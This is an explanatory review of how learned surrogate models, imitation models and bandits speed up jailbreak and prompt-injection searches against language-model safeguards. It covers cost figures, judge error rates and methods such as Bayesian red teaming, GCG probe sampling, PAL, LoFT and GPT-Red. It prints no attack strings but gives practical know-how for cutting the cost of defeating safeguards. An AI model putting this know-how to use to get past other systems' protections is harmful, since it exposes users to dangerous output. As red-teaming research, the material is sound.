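# Learned surrogate evaluators in adversarial testing of language model safeguards

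## What is a surrogate evaluator, and where does it enter an attack search?

A surrogate evaluator is a learned model that predicts the result of an evaluation, using less time or compute than running it. In adversarial testing of language models, that evaluation is an attempted attack, in which a tester sends the model an input, reads the reply and decides whether the model gave help it should have refused. The surrogate estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed before anyone makes it.

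Companies that release language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, equip them with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters around it that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these protections and obtains harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. Red-teaming is the organized search for weaknesses in these safeguards, and its target is the model under test together with any defenses around it. Developers depend on what red teams find because they can train a model to withstand an attack only if they have examples of it.

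### Why the search is expensive

The number of possible inputs is enormous. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues built jailbreaks from 67 components and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they tested 1,500. Running even those on all 360 harmful requests against four models would have required more than two million responses, so they ran small screening tests first and used the full set of requests only on the few candidates that passed.

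Language models also generate text by sampling, so a model may refuse an input on one try and comply with it on the next. A single success shows that an input can work but gives little information about how often it does. Suppose an attacker wants to confirm that a candidate works on more than 75% of requests. The attacker accepts a 5% chance of approving a candidate that works on exactly 75%, and wants an 80% chance of recognizing one that works on 85%. Timm and colleagues calculate that this takes 103 responses per candidate.

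A person or program must then grade each response. Timm and colleagues passed every response through three automatic graders. Human testers cost more. The red-teaming campaigns in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses against jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests, offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. Providers can limit how fast an account sends queries, and their terms may forbid this testing. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated random jailbreak attempts, leaves out frontier models because of a lack of computing power and the terms of service.

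Finding attacks takes more work as safeguards improve. Computer Weekly reported that red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests, but needed hours several model generations later. Automated search also takes many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known 2023 attack that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

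Under these conditions, an inexpensive first filter can save an attacker a lot of money. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one broadly effective jailbreak for cyberattack requests against Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $6,200 if the attacker ran the full test on every candidate. The cost would fall to $581 if the attacker first tried each candidate on eight requests and dropped those that failed more than half. That filter still queries the target eight times per candidate. A surrogate can make the first cut without querying the target, if its predictions are good enough.

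### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe different kinds of successful attacks, from mathematical optimization to human trial and error, as the same loop of a few steps. With a surrogate added, the loop runs as follows.

1. A generator proposes a pool of candidate inputs. The generator may be a person, a language model or a program that edits earlier attempts.
2. The surrogate scores every candidate in the pool.
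3. The search sends some candidates to the target, usually those with the highest scores.
4. A judge, normally an automatic grader, reads each response and decides whether the attack succeeded.
5. The search keeps the best candidates as material for the next round. In some designs it also adds the new verdicts to the surrogate's training data.
6. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

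An automated attack search can run without a surrogate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes automated red-teaming as using an attacker model, a target and a judge, and notes that it requires only query access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, run a similar loop with teams of AI agents that share notes and leaderboards. The agents search for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that another AI agent will read, and they send every candidate they score to the real target.

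The surrogate screens the generator's candidates before they reach the target, so its two kinds of error have different consequences. If it scores a bad candidate too high, the search wastes a query on the target, but the result reveals the mistake. A good candidate that it scores too low is never sent to the target, so the mistake goes undetected.

### Four things a learned model can stand in for

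Let f(x) be the true probability that input x succeeds, meaning that a trusted grader would count the target's response to x as harmful help, and let g(x) be the surrogate's prediction of that probability. The surrogate in the loop above reads x and returns g(x) without producing a response. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) calls such a model a "narrow safety proxy". The paper focuses on the probability that a target returns dangerous content, taken over many runs of the same instruction, which is close to f(x) if the grading is sound.

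A learned model can also stand in for the target itself. The attacker sends candidates to a local imitation of the target and grades its full responses. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) uses a smaller open model, such as Llama-3 8B, as the imitation, and most attacks that succeeded on it also worked on the intended target. This takes more computation per candidate than predicting the result directly, because the imitation has to write a response and a judge has to read it, but it shows the attacker what a success might look like. However, an input can defeat the imitation because of a flaw that the target does not share.

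The judge is also a learned stand-in, for a human grader. It saves labor but not queries, because it needs a response to grade. The distinction between judge and surrogate is not always clear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines an older attack that collected 392 responses to each harmful request. A learned "attacker scorer" picked the most promising response, and a judge then decided whether it counted as a success. The attack's designers had trained both models the same way, on different samples of the same kind of data. The two models will therefore probably make similar mistakes, which makes the judge a weak check on the scorer's choices.

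In the fourth case, a predictor evaluates whole models instead of inputs. It uses a few cheap tests to estimate how a language model would fare against a full suite of attacks, which helps a tester with limited funds decide which models to test fully. It does not rank candidates or guide the search for a particular jailbreak.

### Two gaps

To train a surrogate, a tester usually sends a batch of inputs to the target, lets a judge mark the responses and fits the surrogate to the marks. The surrogate therefore learns to predict the judge. Let j(x) be the probability that the judge marks the target's response to x as a success. The surrogate's total error then splits into two parts:

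g(x) − f(x) = [g(x) − j(x)] + [j(x) − f(x)]

The term g(x) − j(x) is the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the target's behavior as recorded by the judge. The term j(x) − f(x) is the difference between the judge's verdict and real harm. Sending x to the target repeatedly eliminates the first difference, because the share of attempts marked as successes settles at j(x) and the surrogate's prediction is no longer needed. The second difference remains unchanged because the same judge scores every attempt.

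Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that shows how wide it can be. Applied to a single input, it reads

j(x) = TPR × f(x) + FPR × (1 − f(x))

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Take an input that truly succeeds 5% of the time and a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, nearly three times the truth. A surrogate that predicted 14% for this input would look perfect against the judge's records.

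A verdict can differ from actual harm because the grader made a mistake or because people disagree about what counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish instruction compliance, whether the model did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, whether its output could hurt anyone. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A grader that looks for refusal phrases records a successful attack, though a human reader may see nothing that could plausibly do harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, and eight graders drawn from those papers disagreed about identical responses. So f(x) has no value until someone chooses a standard, and many studies simply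 adopt the standard of an existing judge.

### Measures of success and error

The attack success rate (ASR) has two main versions. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that a grader counts as successful, and the per-request rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The per-request rate can be much higher. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. The older attack with 392 responses per request had a reported ASR of 89%, against 31% for a rival. That comparison could not show which attack was better because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rival's figure was based on a single response per request.

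Three numbers describe a judge's errors. The false positive rate is the share of failures that the judge marks as successes. The false negative rate is the share of real successes that it misses. Precision is the share of responses marked as successes that really are successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grading against 600 human labels. It marked 8 of 354 failures as successes, a false positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 successes, a false negative rate of 23.6%. Of the 196 responses it marked as successes, 188 were real, a precision of 96%.

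That 96% precision was measured on a sample in which two in five responses were real jailbreaks. If only one response in a hundred were a real jailbreak, which is plausible for a well-defended target, the same error rates would give a precision of only 25%. Among 10,000 responses, the judge would label as jailbreaks about 76 of the 100 real ones and about 224 of the 9,900 failures. Precision also varies between judges. A human audit in *Escaping Alignment* found real harm in 14% of the responses that one judge had marked as jailbreaks and in 79% of those that another had marked.

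Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The most common version, Spearman's, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n items with no ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Timm and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of expert-built and randomly assembled jailbreaks across ten combinations of model and subject area. The expert-built jailbreaks succeeded far more often, but both kinds tended to do best on the same combinations.

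For a search, a surrogate's average quality matters less than its quality at the top of the list. The ten candidates below are invented.

| Candidate | Surrogate's prediction g(x) | True probability f(x) | Error g(x) − f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.07 |
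| G | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| H | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| J | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The surrogate correctly predicts a mean success rate of 30% across the candidates, and it ranks B to J in the right order. But it ranks A first, predicting a 70% success rate for it. A search that sends only the top-ranked candidate would actually succeed 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a candidate picked at random and more than 50% for B. Choosing the highest score in a pool favors candidates that the surrogate overrates, so this failure need not be bad luck.

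The rank correlation in the table is 0.56, low enough to raise suspicion. In a larger pool, the same kind of mistake barely lowers the correlation. A surrogate that ranked the worst of 100 candidates first and ordered the other 99 perfectly would have a rank correlation of 0.94.

The tester would find the error by running a few true evaluations, which means sending the candidate to the real target and grading the response by a trusted standard. Ten tries with A would yield about one success, compared with the seven the surrogate predicted. It also helps to spread the queries across candidates. One try each with A, B and C gives a 79% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent, and almost all of that chance comes from B and C.

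## How do attack pipelines use a surrogate to decide what to send to the target?

A search that keeps querying the target can use the results to correct its surrogate. When the surrogate overrates a candidate, the target's graded response lowers the surrogate's estimates for that candidate and similar ones. Engineers call planning which true evaluations to run "model management". In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried steering live searches with surrogates, on language models that are now obsolete. Some fitted a statistical model to past results, while others used a smaller language model as a substitute for the target.

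### A Gaussian process that predicts scores

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) searches for inputs that make a chatbot reply offensively. Its method, Bayesian Red Teaming, starts from a fixed pool of up to a million inputs. In the main experiments, it could send 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot. An automatic classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as a success. The surrogate predicts the score for inputs that the search has not tried.

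The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all the inputs as one joint normal distribution. Before the first query, each input has a mean, the best guess at its score, and a variance, the uncertainty of that guess. Each pair of inputs also has a covariance, which determines how far a result for one should shift the estimate for the other. Lee and colleagues calculated the covariance from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Inputs with closer embeddings have a larger covariance.

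Suppose the search has tested a set of inputs X and recorded their scores y. For an untested input x, the new mean and variance are

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where m is the mean before any testing, k is the covariance function and K is the matrix of covariances among the tested inputs. The mean moves up if inputs similar to x scored higher than their original estimates, and down if they scored lower. The variance shrinks as the tested inputs get closer to x, whatever their scores were.

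Suppose every input starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the one tested input scores 0.8. A close neighbor whose correlation with it is 0.9 gets a mean of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A distant input with a correlation of 0.3 gets a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 0.91.

An acquisition rule turns these two numbers into a choice of what to test next. A common one is expected improvement:

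EI(x) = E[max(s(x) − s⁺, 0)]

Here s⁺ is usually the best score so far. The formula averages how far x's score might exceed s⁺, counting any shortfall as zero. With s⁺ at 0.8, the expected improvement is 0.14 for the close neighbor and 0.16 for the distant input. The search would test the distant input because its score is uncertain enough that it could be very high, even though its predicted score is only a third of the close neighbor's.

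A red team wants many different failures, though, and has little use for a single record score. Lee and colleagues therefore capped past scores at 0, the threshold for success, when setting s⁺. In the example, expected improvement becomes 0.73 for the close neighbor and 0.51 for the distant input, so the search returns to the area where it has already succeeded. Left alone, it would collect near-copies of the same input. To prevent this, the method maximizes

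s(x) − λ × Self-BLEU

where Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the successful inputs share, with x added to them. A program can compute this overlap exactly, so the penalty lowers the mean and leaves the variance alone. The search raises λ when its successes become too similar and lowers it when they are more varied than required.

Inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tested inputs, so the method fits the process to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be far apart, and picks ten new inputs at a time. The table gives the percentage of queries that succeeded on five pools. "Most offensive first" is a simple baseline that scores each input separately with the classifier and sends the ones it rates most offensive.

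| Pool of inputs | Random choice | Gaussian process | Most offensive first | Gaussian process that also uses the input's offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Questions written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

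On the Bloom questions, the Gaussian process found about 2,060 successes, and random choice found about 160. But sorting the inputs by offensiveness beat the basic Gaussian process on three of the five pools. When Lee and colleagues added the same offensiveness score as a feature, the Gaussian process matched or beat sorting on all five pools, by up to 11 percentage points.

A version that also replaced words in the inputs did much better, reaching 39.1% on the Bloom questions. The best competing method that generated new inputs reached 12.0%, even though it had already used the chatbot's replies to the entire pool.

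The classifier grades the input and reply together, so an offensive input could raise the score of a mild reply. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the inputs that the classifier found offensive. On the remaining Bloom questions, the process with the extra feature succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% for sorting and 0.6% for random choice. On ConvAI2, the process and sorting tied at 3.4%. The advantage on Bloom therefore does not depend on obviously offensive inputs, but these figures also come from the automatic classifier alone.

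### A small model that filters candidates

Some searches create a new pool of candidates at every step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack, compares 512 candidates per step, each made by changing one token of its current string. It computes each candidate's loss on the target and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to a fixed, compliant opening to its reply.

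In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) passed most of this work to a much smaller "draft" model, which they did not train for the task. The draft was usually GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the main target was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

1. The draft model computes the loss of every candidate.
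2. The target computes the loss of a small random sample, the probe set.
3. A program compares how the two models rank the probe set and calculates an agreement score, α.
4. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest draft losses, and fewer of them when α is high. The target computes their losses.
5. The candidate with the lowest target loss, from either the probe set or the filtered set, becomes the next starting point.

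For a probe set of k candidates, with d again the difference in ranks, the paper prints the agreement score as

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

The formula Zhao and colleagues print for the agreement score α has a 3 where Spearman's rank correlation has a 6. With a 3, α is 0 for exactly reversed rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. Yet they describe 0 as a lack of agreement, and their pseudocode calls for Spearman's correlation. This makes it unclear how to read the average score of 0.45 for GPT-2, the draft model. As a Spearman correlation, 0.45 means moderate agreement, but under the printed formula it would mean that GPT-2 ranked candidates slightly worse than chance.

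The filter keeps (1 − α)B/R candidates, with a minimum of one, where B is the size of the pool and R is a constant. With B = 512 and R = 8, an α of 0.45 keeps 35 candidates. The target also evaluates a probe set of 32, for a total of at most 67 candidates instead of 512. Lower agreement makes the filter keep more candidates, but even at α = 0 it keeps only 64, so the search still discards most of the pool based on a ranking that may be useless. A bad draft model can therefore make the search miss good candidates, but the damage is limited because the search chooses the winner by the target's own loss.

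Probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a 3.5-fold speedup. Zhao and colleagues also report a 5.6-fold speedup, but that figure includes simulated annealing, a separate optimization technique that gave a 3.4-fold speedup by itself. Adding probe sampling to annealing reduced the time per step from 2.7 to 1.6 seconds.

The attack success rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 69% to 81%, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter helps by adding randomness, but most of the improvement probably came from something other than the filter, such as a difference in the code. When they made the probe set as large as the whole pool, the target evaluated every candidate, so the search should have behaved almost exactly like plain GCG. Yet it succeeded on 87% of the validation requests, compared with 66% for GCG.

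Higher agreement between the draft model and the target did not make the attack more successful. Of seven draft models, Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement (0.61) and the lowest success rate (57%), while Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest success rate (91%). High agreement makes the filter stricter, which may partly explain the result. At their average scores, the search would keep 25 candidates with Flan-T5 and 42 with Sheared-LLaMA. The agreement score also covers the whole probe set, while the search depends on the draft model being right about the best few candidates.

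### A local imitation of the target

Probe sampling works only on open models because GCG needs access to the target's internals. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adapts GCG's search to commercial models that reveal only a few token probabilities. In each step, the attacker uses an open model, Vicuna-7B, to propose changes to the string and compute the loss of 128 candidates, then sends the 32 with the lowest loss to the target. After each step, the attacker can also fine-tune Vicuna on the target's latest outputs so that it imitates the target more closely.

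Two of the researchers read the responses and counted an attack as successful only if a response was clearly harmful and useful to an attacker. By this standard, fine-tuning lowered the success rate on Llama 2 from 48% to 42%. On two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it raised the rate from 78% to 84% and from 70% to 74%. Each test had 50 requests, so the differences amount to two or three requests and could easily be due to chance. With fine-tuning, successful searches also used more queries on average, for example 13,400 instead of 10,700 on Llama 2.

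The imitation itself made a larger difference. Adding Vicuna without fine-tuning nearly doubled random search's success rate on requests to Llama 2, from 26% to 48%. It also raised the estimated cost of a full search of 25,000 queries from about $1.45 to $3.60, with $2.15 of that spent on running Vicuna. If failed searches run to the full budget, these prices imply a cost per successful jailbreak of about $5.40 with the imitation and $4.70 without it.

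Even a surrogate that imitated the target perfectly would have predicted only the loss, which is a rough guide to harm. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the intended opening in only six of 37 successful attacks.

Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LoFT*, did all their fine-tuning before the search. They had a commercial model generate sentences similar to harmful requests, collected its answers to them and trained two Vicuna models on the results. GCG then built attack strings using only the Vicuna models, and the target received the finished strings. Shah and colleagues reasoned that an imitation needs to match the target only in the neighborhood of the requests that matter. Human graders judged the responses, with these success rates in percent:

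| Source of the fine-tuning data | Attack on GPT-3.5 | Attack on GPT-4 | Attack on Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.87 | 1.28 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 43.60 | 8.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.60 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 3.38 | 1.03 | 0.52 |

Shah and colleagues report gains of 39, 7 and 0.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Fine-tuning Vicuna models on Claude's answers produced the gains on both GPT models, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers produced the small gain on Claude. Fine-tuning on the target's own answers added about 10 points on GPT-3.5 and nothing on the other two. These results give little support to the theory that a closer copy of the target yields a stronger attack. Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude's data worked better because its sentences stayed closer to the original requests. They also removed refusals from the training data, so the Vicuna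 models learned how the target answers but not which requests it refuses.

The strings built with GPT-4's data got GPT-4 to respond without refusing 89.7% of the time, but only about 1% of attempts produced the harmful information. Most responses were about football because the attack string contained that word.

### Query-efficient attacks in 2026

Three methods from 2026 use the target's real responses, without a model that predicts the response to each new input. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) learns which of 70 known attacks work best on a given model. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's assessment of each response to guide a language model as it rewrites the attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trains an attacker by self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve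 by competing against each other. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections.

| Method | Queries to the target | Grading | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | One for each of 9,036 practice requests, then up to five per test request | The same language model judges practice and test responses | Up to 97% of requests, averaged over 15 open models |
| Tan and colleagues | Up to ten per request | Two evaluators, both separate from the judge that guides the search | 89.8% of requests by one evaluator, averaged over five open models |
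| Wallace and colleagues | Repeated queries during both training and use | Programs and language models check whether an attack is valid and achieves its goal | Under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 |

Shukla and colleagues treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. For each practice request, the search tries one attack and updates its estimate of how well that attack works. Testing all 70 attacks on every practice request would take more than 630,000 queries. One of their best rules for choosing an attack, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each attack and picks the attack with the highest draw. An attack with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so the search still tries it occasionally.

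Learning from fewer practice results lowered the success rate only slightly. On subject areas left out of practice, Thompson sampling succeeded on an average of 84.6% of requests with one attempt each, compared with 86.2% for a method that learned from the results of all 70 attacks on every practice request. The bandit is a minimal surrogate that estimates a success rate for each attack and ignores the request. Versions that also used an embedding of the request did worse, averaging 47% to 70%. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why.

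The 97% figure allows five attempts per request, and about 44% of the test requests worked without any jailbreak. When the search used a small Llama model for practice and then attacked Grok, a commercial model, it succeeded 21% of the time.

Tan and colleagues' method also did best on small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). Within ten queries, it succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, 66% to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% to Claude Haiku 5.5. Its judge rates how relevant, specific and complete each response is, and the attacking model uses the ratings to revise its next attempt. An older method that also learns from judged responses reached about 80% on the same open models with the same ten-query limit, so the more detailed feedback added roughly ten percentage points.

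GPT-Red gets even more information from each query. It can run a draft attack against the defender and see the defender's actions, often with token probabilities and comments from judges. To measure the value of such feedback, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker without GPT-Red's training a fixed number of queries. It succeeded more often when it refined its attacks from one query to the next than when it made independent attempts. GPT-Red's training uses the results of past queries to update the attacker itself, so it proposes better candidates from the start. That training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

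Attacks that an early version found against one defender did not always work on eight others, which suggests that a surrogate fitted to one target may be a poor guide to another. The success rate against GPT-5.6 was low partly because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model.

### When a surrogate still saves queries

A surrogate pays off if it raises the success rate of the candidates sent by more than it raises the cost of choosing them. Let C be the cost of querying the target and grading its response, g the cost of generating a candidate and s the cost of scoring one. Without a surrogate, a fraction p of the candidates succeed. With one, the search scores m candidates for each one it sends, and a fraction q of those sent succeed. Leaving aside the cost of training it, the surrogate saves money when

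(C + m(g + s)) / q < (C + g) / p

On the Bloom questions, Lee and colleagues used a surrogate to raise the success rate from 0.8% to 10.3%. The surrogate would therefore lower the cost per success unless it made each query almost 13 times as expensive. Their candidate pool already existed, so they spent nothing extra on generating candidates.

A surrogate could save far fewer queries in Tan and colleagues' tests on open models. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 89.8% within ten queries would mean that about one attempt in five succeeds. A perfect surrogate would then save about four queries per success, but the attacking model would still have to write the failed candidates, and do so without the feedback that real responses provide.

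A surrogate can save more queries when the target is well defended. Under the same assumption, the 19% success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 within ten queries would mean about one success in 48 attempts. That would predict a 57% success rate within 40 queries, but Tan and colleagues measured 31%. The requests still unbroken after ten queries are evidently harder to break, so an average success rate overstates how often further queries will succeed.

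If one query in 48 succeeds against a target, a thousand queries give a surrogate only about 21 successes to learn from. An attacker could train the surrogate on weaker targets instead, but the search would then depend on predictions that may not hold for the harder target.

The case for a surrogate is stronger when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation, even if few queries are needed. A single test of an AI agent can involve a long series of actions. Some real systems also offer few chances for trial and error. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI-run vending machine business to refine its attacks in. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its assigned goals, including changing a price on the real system. Unlike a surrogate that returns only a score, the simulation produced full responses that the attacker could learn from.

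## Can a small model learn which requests a target will refuse?

A surrogate would be most useful if an attacker could train it once and apply it to new requests. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) describes an early attempt to predict from a prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. BERT, a small language model, predicted refusals better than simpler statistical methods.

The randomness of ChatGPT's replies limits how accurate any such predictor can be. If ChatGPT refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the best possible guess about a single reply is right 70% of the time. Researchers can avoid this limit by sending each prompt many times and predicting how often it succeeds.

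### Comparing two variants of a request

In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues took this approach to train their "narrow safety proxy". They chose 80 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and used a single attack technique to write 75 variants of each. They sent every variant 20 times to each of three targets, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and a Qwen model.

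They counted any reply of 300 characters or fewer as a refusal. GPT-5-nano judged each longer reply three times, and the reply counted as a success if any verdict was "unsafe". This rule misses fewer real successes but produces more false positives. For example, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies on one reading would flag 14% over three independent readings.

The proxy, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B, reads two variants of the same request and predicts which has the higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because success rates depend heavily on the topic. Variants of a request about suicide might all succeed less than 10% of the time, while variants about password cracking succeed more than half the time. A model trained to predict the rates themselves can greatly reduce its error just by recognizing the topic, but that doesn't help it choose between variants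 of one request.

A simple model shows why comparisons avoid this problem. Suppose the success probability f of a variant follows

log(f / (1 − f)) = a + b

where a depends on the request and b on the variant. Two variants of the same request share the same a, so only the difference in b determines which does better. Predicting rates directly gave an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 69% to 79% for comparisons on new requests.

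However, comparing two variants does not give a success rate. The better one might work 90% of the time or only 2%. An attacker can therefore use the proxy to choose which variant to try first, but not to decide whether a request is worth attempting or when to give up.

### From pairs to a ranking

To choose what to send, the attacker needs a single ranking of all the variants, and pairwise predictions can contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues combine them with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each variant i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

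P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. If rᵢⱼ is the proxy's predicted probability that i beats j, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability from the formula, a program finds the scores that minimize

−Σ [rᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − rᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)]

Suppose the proxy gives variant A a 73% chance of beating B, and B a 73% chance of beating C. Scores spaced one point apart would fit both predictions but would also give A an 88% chance of beating C. If the proxy puts that chance at only 60%, no set of scores fits all three predictions. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.46, 0 and −0.46, which imply a 61% chance that A beats B, 61% that B beats C, and 72% that A beats C.

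A high score reflects the proxy's confidence that a variant beats the others, not the variant's success rate. It is unclear which method produced the published results, because Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model in their text but label the results "Borda", the name of a simpler method that usually adds up each item's wins.

### Accuracy on new requests

The proxy's accuracy depends on how much of the test material it saw in training. The table gives the percentage of pairs it ordered correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives results for a proxy trained to predict which variant more often gets a long answer, whether or not the answer is harmful.

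| Target | New pairs of known variants | New variants of known requests | New requests | Long answers, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.6 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen | 99.3 | 84.3 | 73.5 | 79.2 |

The 99% scores mostly reflect memorization. If variant A beats B and B beats C in the training data, the proxy can infer that A beats C without having learned why variants succeed. Testing on new variants is harder, but the proxy has still trained on many other variants of the same request.

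The proxy's usefulness depends mainly on how it performs on new requests. For a known request, the attacker has already collected 1,500 replies (20 for each of 75 variants) and can reuse the variant that worked best. At least one variant succeeded for 99% to 100% of requests, so the attacker would almost always have a working jailbreak before training the proxy.

On new requests, the proxy did best on Llama-3-8B, the same model as the proxy. Its scores of 69% and 74% on the other two targets are probably a better guide to how it would do on a commercial model. But these scores are less precise than the large number of test pairs suggests, because all the pairs come from 20 requests. If accuracy varied between requests with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would have a standard error of more than three points.

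Zhang and colleagues also left out pairs whose measured success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. An attacker's pool would include such pairs, so the proxy would order a smaller share of pairs correctly in practice. Many of the extra mistakes would matter little, because the two variants would have similar success rates.

The filter leaves some noise in the data because 20 replies give only a rough estimate of a variant's success rate. If two variants both truly succeed half the time, there is about a 27% chance that their measured rates will differ by at least 20 points. The pair then stays in the data with a random label, which lowers the accuracy that even a perfect proxy could reach.

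For all three targets, the proxy was better at predicting whether an answer would be long than whether it would be harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short refusal is a direct sign of the target's safeguards, while a verdict of harm also depends on a judge's opinion. But long answers are a poor goal for an attacker, because a target can respond without giving harmful information, as GPT-4 often did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

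### Does the proxy repay its training data?

Zhang and colleagues used the proxy to rank 100 variants of each request and kept the top 20. The average success rate of these variants was 7 to 18 percentage points higher than that of the whole pool. For GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench requests, the average rose from 42.5% to 49.7%.

The number of queries needed for a first success fell much more sharply, from 65.5 to 14.7 on the same requests. But collecting the data took 80 × 75 × 20 = 120,000 replies from each target. If the proxy saves 50.8 queries per request, an attacker breaks even after

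120,000 / (65.5 − 14.7) ≈ 2,400 requests

The same calculation for every target and benchmark gives:

| Target and benchmark | Queries to first success without the proxy | With the proxy | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, JailbreakBench | 11.0 | 1.8 | 13,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, JailbreakBench | 11.2 | 1.4 | 12,200 |
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 41.7 | 11.9 | 4,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HarmBench | 65.5 | 14.7 | 2,400 |
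| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 26.2 | 10.1 | 7,500 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 126.8 | 16.2 | 1,100 |

Even the best case requires about three times as many requests as the 360 in Timm and colleagues' comparison of safeguards.

These figures may not hold if the target changes, since an update could make the training data obsolete. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether all the requests in this test were new to the proxy. If some were not, the savings on new requests are probably smaller.

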